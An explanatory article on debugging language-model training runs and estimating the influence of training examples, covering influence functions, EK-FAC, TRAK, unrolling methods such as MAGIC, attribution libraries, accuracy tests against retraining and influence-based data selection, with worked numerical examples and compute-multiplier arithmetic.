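# Training-Run Debugging and Data Attribution: How Understanding a Model Can Make It More Capable

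## Two routes from understanding a model to training it better

Training-run debugging means finding out why a neural network does worse in training than its developers expected. In the neighbouring field of training-data attribution, researchers estimate how a model's behaviour would change if they removed, added or reweighted particular training examples. Both belong to a wider effort to understand large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Much of that effort began as safety research by people who wanted to know why a model gives its answers before anyone relies on them. Knowing why a model fails also helps a developer train one that fails less. How much it helps is hard to determine, because that depends on what counts as understanding and on what the developer could have done without it.

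### A training run, in order

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. Companies seldom publish the details of how they train their models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception. It describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and was released with the training data, the logs and 380 saved states of the models. The largest model, with about 379 billion parameters, is a convenient example.

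Training starts with the data mix, the proportions of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and foreign-language text that the model will see. Choosing, filtering, weighting and ordering this material is called data curation. The K2 Team chose its mix before the main run. It predicted how a full-scale model trained on each candidate mix would score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and compared the predictions. Such predictions come from small experiments, because nobody can afford to try ten mixes at full size. A small, cheap model that developers use to make decisions for a larger one is called a proxy model.

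Then comes a loop. The training program draws a batch of text sequences, each 8,192 tokens long in K2-Horizon's case, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the batch: a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Next the program computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, then moves the weights the other way. In its simplest form:

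new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Adam, the best-known optimizer, also keeps running averages of past gradients, so the team has to save this optimizer state along with the weights. A saved copy of both is called a checkpoint. If the run goes wrong, the team can do a rollback, which means restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

Pretraining runs this loop on a huge and varied body of text and takes most of the compute. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Many developers now follow this with midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any intermediate phase, usually on more specialised data. For K2-Horizon, it used about 1.9 trillion tokens. Post-training comes last and turns a predictor of text into something people can use. The K2 Team trained five copies of the model by reinforcement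 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the optimizer reinforces whatever scored well, with one copy each for search, tool use and three other domains. It then merged the copies and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Each stage starts from the previous stage's final checkpoint, so an early fault carries into later stages, and the model may train on trillions more tokens before anyone notices an odd behaviour.

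### What developers see and what they miss

During training, a developer mostly watches the loss curve, the benchmark scores of intermediate checkpoints, and the speed and health of the hardware. The loss curve can look fine while something is badly wrong.

Hugging Face, which hosts and builds open models, describes such a case in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). It was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, which took 384 GPUs nearly a month. For two days the loss fell smoothly and nothing in the logs looked odd. At around 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the model's benchmark scores with those of its earlier SmolLM2 at the same point in training. The new model was doing worse, although it had nearly twice the parameters and a better data mix.

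The engineers had already tested almost everything else that differed between the two, so they suspected tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model's layers across several GPUs. SmolLM2 had been small enough not to need it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the split and again without it, and the split version had higher loss and lower scores. Comparing the weights of the two runs led them to the bug. The program had given every GPU in a group the same random seed, so starting weights that should have been independent were correlated. They changed a few lines of code and restarted the run from the beginning. They had relied mainly on a good reference point and a controlled comparison, and looked inside the network only once, late in the search, with a simple check.

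Other causes are harder to find this way. Neither a loss curve nor a benchmark score identifies the data behind a behaviour. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil-first language model, records a drop in training loss at the start of the final stage, when the learning rate began to fall, the data mix changed and the text sequences got longer, all at once. The developers acknowledge that the curve cannot show how much each change contributed.

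Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this habit with ordinary bugs, which make a score collapse or a training metric jump and so lead back to a specific change. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other modes.

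Because the loss is a single number, it also may not reveal numerical problems inside the model. Some internal quantity, such as the size of the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), can grow for a long time before the loss changes. The change may then be a loss spike, a sudden rise that can recover by itself or ruin the run. Hugging Face says that its engineers do not fully understand these instabilities and that they become more frequent at scale.

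### Three things people call understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation by working out what its neurons, layers and larger circuits do and how they produce an answer together. Data attribution means trying to trace a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Engineering telemetry is everything the training program logs about the run, such as loss, speed, gradient sizes and hardware faults.

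Attribution has the clearest definition of the three. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary of work from 2023, defines it with a counterfactual question: if someone added a copy of one training example to the dataset, how would the trained weights, and therefore the model's outputs, change? Retraining the model for every example would answer this exactly but would take far too much compute. Researchers therefore approximate the answer, most famously with formulas called influence functions. The number an attribution method assigns to an example for a chosen behaviour is called its influence score.

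An invented example may help distinguish the three. Suppose a team halfway through pretraining switches to a data mix with more school material and raises the learning rate on the same day. A week later, the model's score on arithmetic questions has dropped from 70 to 55 percent, while the overall loss has kept falling.

The team would learn from telemetry when the trouble began. Checkpoint scores fell in the first two days after the switch, and the gradients have kept their usual size, so a numerical breakdown is unlikely. The team cannot tell from the logs alone whether the change in data or the change in learning rate caused the drop. To find out, it would have to return to the last good checkpoint and train briefly with only one of the two changes.

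With data attribution, the team would choose a target, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer on those arithmetic questions, and compute each new document's influence score on it. The most harmful documents are a large batch of worksheets in which a faulty converter moved the answer column down a row, so that every problem sits beside the answer to a different problem. Because the scores are estimates, the team would still want to continue training without the worksheets to see whether the model's arithmetic recovers.

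Mechanistic interpretability would give a different sort of answer. A researcher might find that the middle layers still compute the correct sum and that a later component overwrites it with a number from a neighbouring line. So the model can still add, and a small repair may be enough. But this finding leads to the worksheets only if somebody thinks to search for pages laid out in that way. (An engineer who spent an afternoon reading the new school material might have found them too, and at far less expense.)

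In practice, these categories overlap. Many useful measurements of weights, activations, gradients or optimizer state fall between telemetry and interpretability. Teams use these internal diagnostics to explain how a run behaves, and can log the size of a gradient without any theory of how the model does addition. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces data attribution to data-centric AI and the study of internal components to mechanistic interpretability, but argues that the two fields use much the same techniques: removing something and seeing what changes, following gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. Anthropic presented influence functions as a complementary approach to interpretability that starts from a model's behaviour and works down.

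### Two routes to a better model

One route uses data attribution to improve the training data. A developer picks a behaviour, estimates which examples help or harm it, changes the data accordingly and trains again. If this works, the model learns more from each unit of compute. The process can go wrong if the estimates are poor, if the chosen behaviour is too narrow to represent general ability, or if a gain on a proxy model shrinks at full size.

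Developers can also trace a problem to the training data by examining the model's internals. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a tool that turns activations into readable text, and the text suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to malformed training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The tool's output can include fabrications, as the paper documents at length, so the researchers confirmed the guess by inspecting the data.

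The other route is to use a model's internals to diagnose training problems, so that fewer runs are lost or slowed. This saves the compute that a crash, a rollback or an unnoticed fault would have wasted, even if the model turns out no better than its developers planned. Developers who understand why runs become unstable may also be able to train faster, because teams that fear loss spikes tend to keep the learning rate low.

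### Compute multipliers and capability spillover

Both kinds of gain can be expressed as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gives the example of a model that solves 40 percent of some set of coding tasks and costs $10 million to train. With a 2x multiplier, the same model would cost $5 million. He wrote that frontier companies often find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and very occasionally one of about 10x.

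SmolLM3 shows that the multiplier from avoiding waste depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. Because of the restart, Hugging Face processed about 12 trillion tokens to get a model trained on 11 trillion, so a test that caught the seed bug before launch would have been worth about 1.09x. If nobody had caught the bug, Hugging Face expected to end up with a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost, so catching it was worth nearly 2x compared with that outcome.

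The multiplier also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C, and f can vary with C. One of the paper's comparisons is between the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the older LSTM. Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the gain in this comparison was 6.3x at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. A multiplier that a team measures on a proxy model may therefore grow or shrink in the full run.

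The method itself also uses compute, which reduces the gain. If a run takes C units of compute, the new data gives a multiplier f, and scoring and discovery take s units, the net multiplier is C / (C/f + s). For example, with a multiplier of 1.2, a run that took 100 units now needs 83.3. If scoring and discovery take 10 units, the net multiplier is only about 1.07, and if they take 16.7, there is no gain. A fair test gives each method the same total compute, including what it uses for scoring and discovery.

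Capability spillover is a gain in general capability or training efficiency caused by research done for understanding or safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) raised this worry under an earlier name, "capabilities externalities", and urged safety researchers to report them alongside their safety results. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses "capability spillover" more narrowly, for a case in its mathematical model where extra safety compute speeds up capability progress. The strength of that effect, 0.2, is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence of how large real spillovers are.

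This raises two questions, the first of which is whether the gains came from interpretability. The definition requires interpretability to have caused the improvement, so a better dataset or a rescued training run does not qualify just because its developers used a gradient or looked at an activation. People disagree about exactly what qualifies.

The other question is how large the gains are compared with those from simpler alternatives, such as a quality filter, a rerun with one change undone, or a benchmark comparison with last year's model. Epoch AI argues that most of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given capability may come from better data, though it stresses that the evidence is thin. But the improvements it lists are filtering, better mixes, synthetic text and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), and a team can do all of these without estimating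 how any single training example influences the model.

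## How the influence of a training example is estimated

Influence functions approximate the effect of deleting one training example and retraining the model from scratch (leave-one-out retraining). Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017.

### From retraining to a formula

Suppose training finds the weights that minimise the average loss over N examples. Now give one of those examples, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

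average loss + ε × (loss on z)

With ε = −1/N, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to deleting the example. For a small ε, the best weights shift slightly, and calculus gives the size of the shift.

At the best weights, the gradient of this sum is zero. The extra term adds ε × (gradient of z) to it, so the weights must move until the gradient of the average loss has changed by the opposite amount. The Hessian, written H, describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. It is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. Therefore

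H × (shift in weights) = −ε × (gradient of z)

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of the table, H⁻¹, gives the shift itself. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the target then gives the change in whatever behaviour the developer cares about. With ε = −1/N, the estimated effect of deleting z is

change in target ≈ (1/N) × (gradient of target) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z)

The gradient of z shows which weights the example pushes on and how hard, and the gradient of the target shows how much each weight affects the behaviour in question. The inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the weights. The same push moves the weights much further where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply, because moving them in a steep direction would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

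Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that a developer can multiply the target's gradient by H⁻¹ once and reuse the result for every training example. Each example then requires computing only one gradient and one dot product.

Suppose a model with a single weight m is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of ½(m − x)². The best m is the mean, 4. If the target is m itself, its gradient is 1. The second derivative of the loss is also 1, and so is its inverse. The gradient of the loss on the example 10 is m − x = 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that deleting the 10 will change m by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

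The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature for all four points. Removing one point lowers the curvature, so dividing −6 by 3 instead of 4 gives the right answer. Equivalently, the best m is (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0. For a mean of N numbers, the estimate is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, so with a million numbers it is too small by one part in a million. Neural networks introduce more serious errors than this one.

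### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumed that there is a single best set of weights and that training reached it. A large network usually has many settings that fit the data equally well, so the Hessian H has no inverse. Developers also stop training well before the loss reaches a minimum. At that point H can have negative curvature, and the formula then no longer describes how the trained weights would respond to giving an example more or less weight.

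Basu and colleagues found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow image classifiers but often wrong in deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, the estimates were highly imprecise. Their quality also depended on the network's architecture, the regularisation and which test images the researchers picked. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments to find the cause, checking the validation procedures as well as the estimates.

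Bae and colleagues gave a different reply in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). In practice, people replace H with G + λI. Here G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, is a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights and so never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, so that the inverse exists. (In the example with four numbers, λ = 0.5 would raise the curvature from 1 to 1.5 and shrink the estimate from −1.5 to −1.) Bae and colleagues worked out which problem this modified formula solves. It gives the first-order response, as ε moves away from zero, of the weights that minimise

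(change in outputs on the training data) + ε × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared change in weights)

The proximal Bregman response describes how the existing model would change if it had to fit the training example z a little better while staying close to its present outputs and weights. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the damped formula the exact influence for a different object.

A developer deciding what data to delete needs to know what a model trained without that data would be like. That model could differ a great deal from the current model after a small adjustment, so an estimate can be accurate about the adjustment and still not be what the developer needs. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the proximal response, which is an adjustment of this kind. They left open how well it captures training, and expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network,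 such as the formation of complex circuits.

### Making it affordable

The Hessian H of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Before 2023, researchers mostly avoided constructing it by iteratively approximating the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient. This could take thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient, and the largest model anyone had used this method on had 300 million parameters.

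Grosse and colleagues estimated influence in a model with 52 billion parameters using EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. EK-FAC treats each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of the activations coming in and the gradients coming back from the output. EK-FAC records how each of these varies over a sample of text in its own small table, then combines the two tables as if the activations and gradients were independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature table has 10¹² entries, while the two small tables have a million each. The eigenvalue correction then measures the curvature directly along each of the combined table's main directions, which adds another million numbers. Inverting the small tables takes little compute, and a team has to do it only once for all its queries.

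The gradients of the training examples must still be computed. Grosse and colleagues computed them once for dozens of queries and also used keyword matching to narrow down the candidates. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they analysed only the feed-forward layers. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. In a much smaller test, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that fitting the factors took about 1.2 hours for a model with some 1.6 million analysed parameters. It also reports that an alternative, Arnoldi iteration, gave poor estimates and required about 120 times as much computation per comparison.

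Gradient tracing leaves out the curvature altogether. One plain training step on z moves the weights by −(learning rate) × (gradient of z), so it changes the loss on a query by roughly

−(learning rate) × (gradient of query) · (gradient of z)

TracIn, published in 2020, sums these dot products over several checkpoints, and simpler versions use a single checkpoint. The method needs no Hessian, but it estimates only an example's immediate effect and doesn't account for how later training changed that effect.

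Storage is another obstacle. For a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes at standard precision, so the gradients of a million examples would take 4 million gigabytes. Random projection compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the dot products. With 4,096 numbers per example, the million gradients fit into about 16 gigabytes. Compression also makes any curvature table easy to invert, because the table has only as many rows as the compressed gradient has numbers. *TRAK* (Park and colleagues, 2023) uses random projection. It trains several models on random subsets of the data, then computes and projects each example's gradient in each model. It also records how far each model was from certainty on the example, and combines these quantities into scores across the models.

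TRAK's approximations make it less accurate, and *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the errors mathematically. Treating the network as linear introduces a substantial error, but the estimates still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projection can add another significant error, and with too few dimensions the method may no longer find the influential examples reliably. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they apply to large networks only by analogy.

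The most faithful methods follow the training run itself, which researchers call unrolling. An example used at step t gives the weights a push, and every later step transforms that push:

effect ≈ (learning rate) × (gradient of target at the end) × (product of (I − learning rate × H) over later steps) × (gradient of z at step t)

In the four-number example, the curvature is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each later step keeps 90 percent of the displacement. After 20 steps, only 12 percent is left. A document's influence can therefore depend on when the model saw it, which a formula based on the final checkpoint cannot capture.

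SOURCE approximates this product by cutting the run into a few segments and holding the curvature and gradients constant within each. MAGIC instead treats the whole training run as one long computation and backpropagates through all of it, which gives the exact derivative of the final target with respect to every example's weight. Researchers call a derivative taken through training a metagradient.

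| Method | What it needs | Main computation | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint and a sample of the training data | Fitting the curvature, then one gradient per candidate example | Small curvature tables and one corrected value per weight |
| Gradient tracing | One or more checkpoints | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Only the scores, if it streams the data |
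| TRAK | Several models trained on random subsets | Training those models, then one gradient per example in each | A short compressed gradient per example and model |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from several parts of the run | Curvature and gradients for each segment | The checkpoints and their curvature tables |
| MAGIC | A training run that the team can replay exactly | Backpropagation through every training step, for each query | Saved training states, whose number grows slowly with the length of the run |

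Unrolling is out of reach for anyone who has only a finished open-weight model, except when studying their own fine-tuning of it.

### What the 2026 libraries can run

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the research group EleutherAI that includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar. TrackStar is an influence function for very large datasets. It compresses the gradients and corrects them with a simple estimate of curvature. Users of the library can store compressed gradients for later queries, or score a stream of text and keep only the results. For MAGIC, they can choose to use less disk space or less computation. With the option that uses less computation, the number of saved states grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100 saved states.

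On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Bergson could handle models with up to 72 billion parameters using plain gradient dot products and up to 14 billion using EK-FAC.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a rival library and run it on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. Part of its speed comes from not computing a full gradient when it is more efficient to work with the gradient's two factors, the incoming activations and the returning gradients. With sequences of 512 tokens, dattri-LLM scored 613 sequences a second by gradient dot product on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 6.9 a second at 110 billion. With EK-FAC, it scored 337 and 5.6. In the same test, Bergson scored 68.8 and 4.9 sequences a second by dot product. With EK-FAC, Bergson scored 2.9 a second on the smallest model and 0.5 at 7 billion parameters, and ran out of memory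 at 14 billion.

These are the developers' own benchmarks, and the EK-FAC comparison is uneven because dattri-LLM compressed its curvature tables while Bergson used full-size ones. Liu and colleagues also ran a more even comparison, with equal batch sizes and full-size gradients on a 410-million-parameter model. For the one-query job, dattri-LLM took 45 seconds with dot products and 223 with EK-FAC, while Bergson took 53 and 278.

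Speed still limits how much data a developer can score. The largest K2-Horizon model saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining. At 6.9 sequences a second on four GPUs, scoring that much text would take more than 500 GPU-years, or about three weeks on 10,000 GPUs, even without any curvature. This is a rough extrapolation from a short benchmark, but the order of magnitude is plausible because scoring a sequence takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, as training on it does. Scoring the whole corpus with the full-size model therefore takes about as much compute as another training run, which would cancel out any compute multiplier below about two. Scoring a sample of the data or using a smaller model takes less compute, but each adds a source of error.

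### Testing the scores against retraining

The linear datamodelling score is a common test of the accuracy of influence estimates. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. They predict each model's behaviour by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour across the models, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

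Quirke and colleagues did this with 400 retrained copies of the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184. The methods that a developer could afford to run on a large model thus gave estimates that were only weakly related to the true influence.

Influence scores that are only weakly predictive can still be useful for selecting large groups of training data, and more predictive scores are more useful. In another test, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity. They trained only a small add-on to the weights, which greatly reduces the compute needed for unrolling. They then used MAGIC to find the 10 percent of tokens that contributed most to the model's biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without those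 tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, whereas removing a random 10 percent raised it by 0.003.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort the errors of unrolling methods into three kinds: a formula that does not match the actual training procedure, the straight-line approximation, and numerical noise in the hardware. They found that noise was minor and that the worst mismatch between formula and training was in the optimizer. Existing formulas assume plain gradient steps, but nearly everyone trains with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Removing one example therefore also changes the size of the steps on other examples.

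Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared the estimates from both versions with the results of replaying the run with one example left out of one step. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the AdamW version raised the correlation with the replay results from 0.372 to 0.734. For Llama 3.2-1B, it raised the correlation from 0.156 to 0.276 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 0.330 to 0.665 at the lowest.

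The remaining error comes mainly from the straight-line approximation, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps after the example. On a small image classifier, the corrected method's correlation was 0.791 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but only 0.090 at 10⁻³. This suggests that the method will do poorly in pretraining, which combines long runs with comparatively high learning rates, and better in short fine-tuning runs.

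Liu and colleagues tested the AdamW method and the others on larger models. They trained on 512 short sequences for only 16 updates, then removed 50 sequences one at a time.

| Method | GPT-2, random subsets (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, single removals (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, single removals | OLMo-3-7B, single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.833 | out of memory | out of memory |
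| AdamW method, compressed | not tested | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.773 | 0.275 | out of disk space |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

The same method can score very differently in the two GPT-2 columns because the experiments differ in length, data and what they remove, so a correlation means little unless you know which test produced it. More computation doesn't guarantee a better estimate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE took nearly eight hours to score 64 queries and did worse than a compressed EK-FAC that took 50 seconds. Nobody has run this kind of test at the largest model size, 110 billion parameters, where Liu and colleagues measured speed and memory but not accuracy.

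Retraining is an imperfect standard because two runs on identical data give different models if the random starting weights or the data order differ. The effect of one document can be too small to distinguish from that variation. Quirke and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from several training runs.

### When removals do not add up

Data curation usually removes or adds thousands of documents at once. The common methods treat the effect of a group as the sum of the individual effects, but that sum is wrong even for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. Deleting the 3 alone raises the mean by 0.33, and deleting the 10 alone lowers it by 2, so the two changes add up to −1.67. Deleting both leaves a mean of 1.5, a change of −2.5. The influence estimates for the two deletions, +0.25 and −1.5, add up to −1.25, half the true effect.

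Redundancy causes a more serious version of this problem. If a corpus contains two copies of the only page about some village, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, while deleting both removes the village from the training data. Yet each page gets a score near zero, and so does the pair. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, validated its scores by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed, but still cautions that the scores do not necessarily predict how large the effect of a removal will be. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) instead uses the response to reweighting the whole group as its reference, and treats the usual formula as a linear approximation of it. However, that reference is still the proximal response, which is not the same as the effect of retraining.

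### Influential examples that do not state the fact

When a model correctly completes "The capital of France is", the most influential training sentences are often not the ones that name Paris as the capital. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* with small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed the training sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical construction and trained a second model without them. They then kept only the test items that the original model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence scores picked out the removed sentences.

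Up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the construction found in sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts, the best method reached 35 percent on a general corpus and 26 percent on Wikipedia, counting only sentences that named both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences named only one part and 19 percent named both.

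Part of this is an artefact. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight. But part of it may accurately reflect how these models learn. Their filter also removed sentences that named only one half of a fact, unless that name was too common, so those sentences may have helped to teach the fact. The second Wikipedia model was also nearly as accurate as the full one on facts that the corpus supported (17.3 versus 20.5 percent). The models evidently got many answers right without relying on a sentence that stated the fact, perhaps by favouring cities that come up often.

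Studies of larger models found similar problems. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found a supporting document among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse at retrieving statements of a fact than BM25, a decades-old formula for keyword search. Grosse and colleagues saw influence fall almost to zero when a training sequence mentioned the answer before the subject of the question. The choice of target may partly explain these results. Scores based on the loss tend to favour texts that share generic features with the query, while a target defined on a concept inside the model can be more specific.

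A developer who wants to correct a false statement in the training data should therefore start with keyword search, which takes less compute and often finds more of the relevant sentences. Influence scores are more useful when the documents that cause a behaviour may not resemble it, but the developer would still have to remove the suspected documents and retrain at least a small model to find out whether they were responsible.

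## Choosing training data by influence scores

To curate data with influence scores, developers first pick a target, a set of example tasks that represents what the finished model should be good at. They use a proxy model to score a sample of candidate documents for their influence on that target. Then they fit a predictor that takes little compute and estimates the score from the text alone, and run it over the whole pool. They keep the documents with the highest predicted scores and train the real model on those.

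The predictor saves compute because it needs only one forward pass through a small model, whereas computing an actual influence score requires a gradient. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, trained a 68-million-parameter encoder (a model that turns a text into a short list of numbers) to reproduce influence rankings from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The encoder scored examples 35 times faster than a gradient method running on Qwen3-4B, and 18 times faster than the same method running on a proxy with 1.7 billion parameters. Compared with using that proxy, the encoder saved more time than its training took once it had scored about 25,000 examples. But its accuracy dropped sharply on kinds of text missing from its training sample, so the sample has to resemble the pool being scored.

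### Selecting text for pretraining

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) cut C4, a standard scrape of web text, into about 217 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. They used TRAK with four proxy models of 125 million parameters each to estimate how much each sequence would help on three targets: LAMBADA (completing a passage), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and Jeopardy (trivia). They needed no predictor because they scored the whole pool. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the best-scoring text. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest would have seen about 26 billion tokens.

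Across 15 benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3 percent, against 36.3 for the same model trained on random C4 text. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute also averaged 38.3, so Engstrom and colleagues claim a compute multiplier of 2x. That figure depends on the choice of benchmarks, because the two models were good at different things. The gains from selection came mostly in reading comprehension and world knowledge, which resemble the targets. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, selection lowered the score from 44.9 to 42.3, while the larger model scored 50.1.

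The 2x figure also excludes the compute used for scoring. Four small models processed more than 200 billion tokens, which by a rough estimate takes three times as much compute as the 1.3-billion-parameter run. The selection would therefore have to serve several runs, or a larger model, before it saved compute overall. Engstrom and colleagues put this more optimistically, noting that models in practical use are far larger than the proxies and that a team can reuse the scores as long as it trains on the same pool.

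*MATES* (Yu, Das and Xiong, 2024) rescores the data during training. Every 10,000 steps, it trains the current model for one step on a single example and records how much the loss on LAMBADA changes. It repeats this for tens of thousands of examples, starting from the same weights each time. It then trains a small predictor based on BERT, an older language model, to estimate these changes, and uses the estimates to select a fifth of the pool for the next 10,000 steps.

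Yu, Das and Xiong trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens selected from C4 by influence scores. Compared with random selection, this raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 44.5 to 45.8 percent for the smaller model and from 46.4 to 47.5 percent for the larger. Selection took 22 percent of the total compute for the smaller model and 12 percent for the larger. Even with selection included, the larger model matched the accuracy of random selection with 43 percent of the compute, a multiplier of about 2.3.

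A gain of 1.1 points is worth more than a doubling of compute because accuracy rises slowly late in training, so a model trained on random text needs much more compute to gain one more point. For the same reason, a small measurement error in accuracy becomes a large error in the multiplier. The standard errors on the individual benchmarks ran from 0.5 to about 2 points, so the 2.3 multiplier is much less certain than it looks.

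Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, borrowed their mathematics from control theory, which engineers use to steer things like rockets. The weights of the model are the state of the system, and the importance of each document is the control. Their method, PDS, looks for the document weights that minimise the target loss summed over all training steps, so it rewards learning quickly as well as ending up with a low loss. A document z gets the score

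score of z = sum over steps t of λ(t+1) · (gradient of z at step t)

where λ follows a rule that runs backwards from the last step:

λ(t) = λ(t+1) + (gradient of target at step t) − learning rate × H × λ(t+1)

For each weight, λ(t) is how much a small shift in that weight at step t would raise the target loss over the rest of the run. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a document with a high positive score lowers the target loss. The last term accounts for the gradual fading of a weight change's effect, which unrolling methods also track. For example, suppose a run has three steps, a single model weight, a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a target gradient that is always 1. Working back from the last step, λ is 1, then 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9, then 1.9 + 1 − 0.19 = 2.71. The same weight change therefore has 2.71 times as much effect in the first step as in the last, because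 it affects the target loss over more steps.

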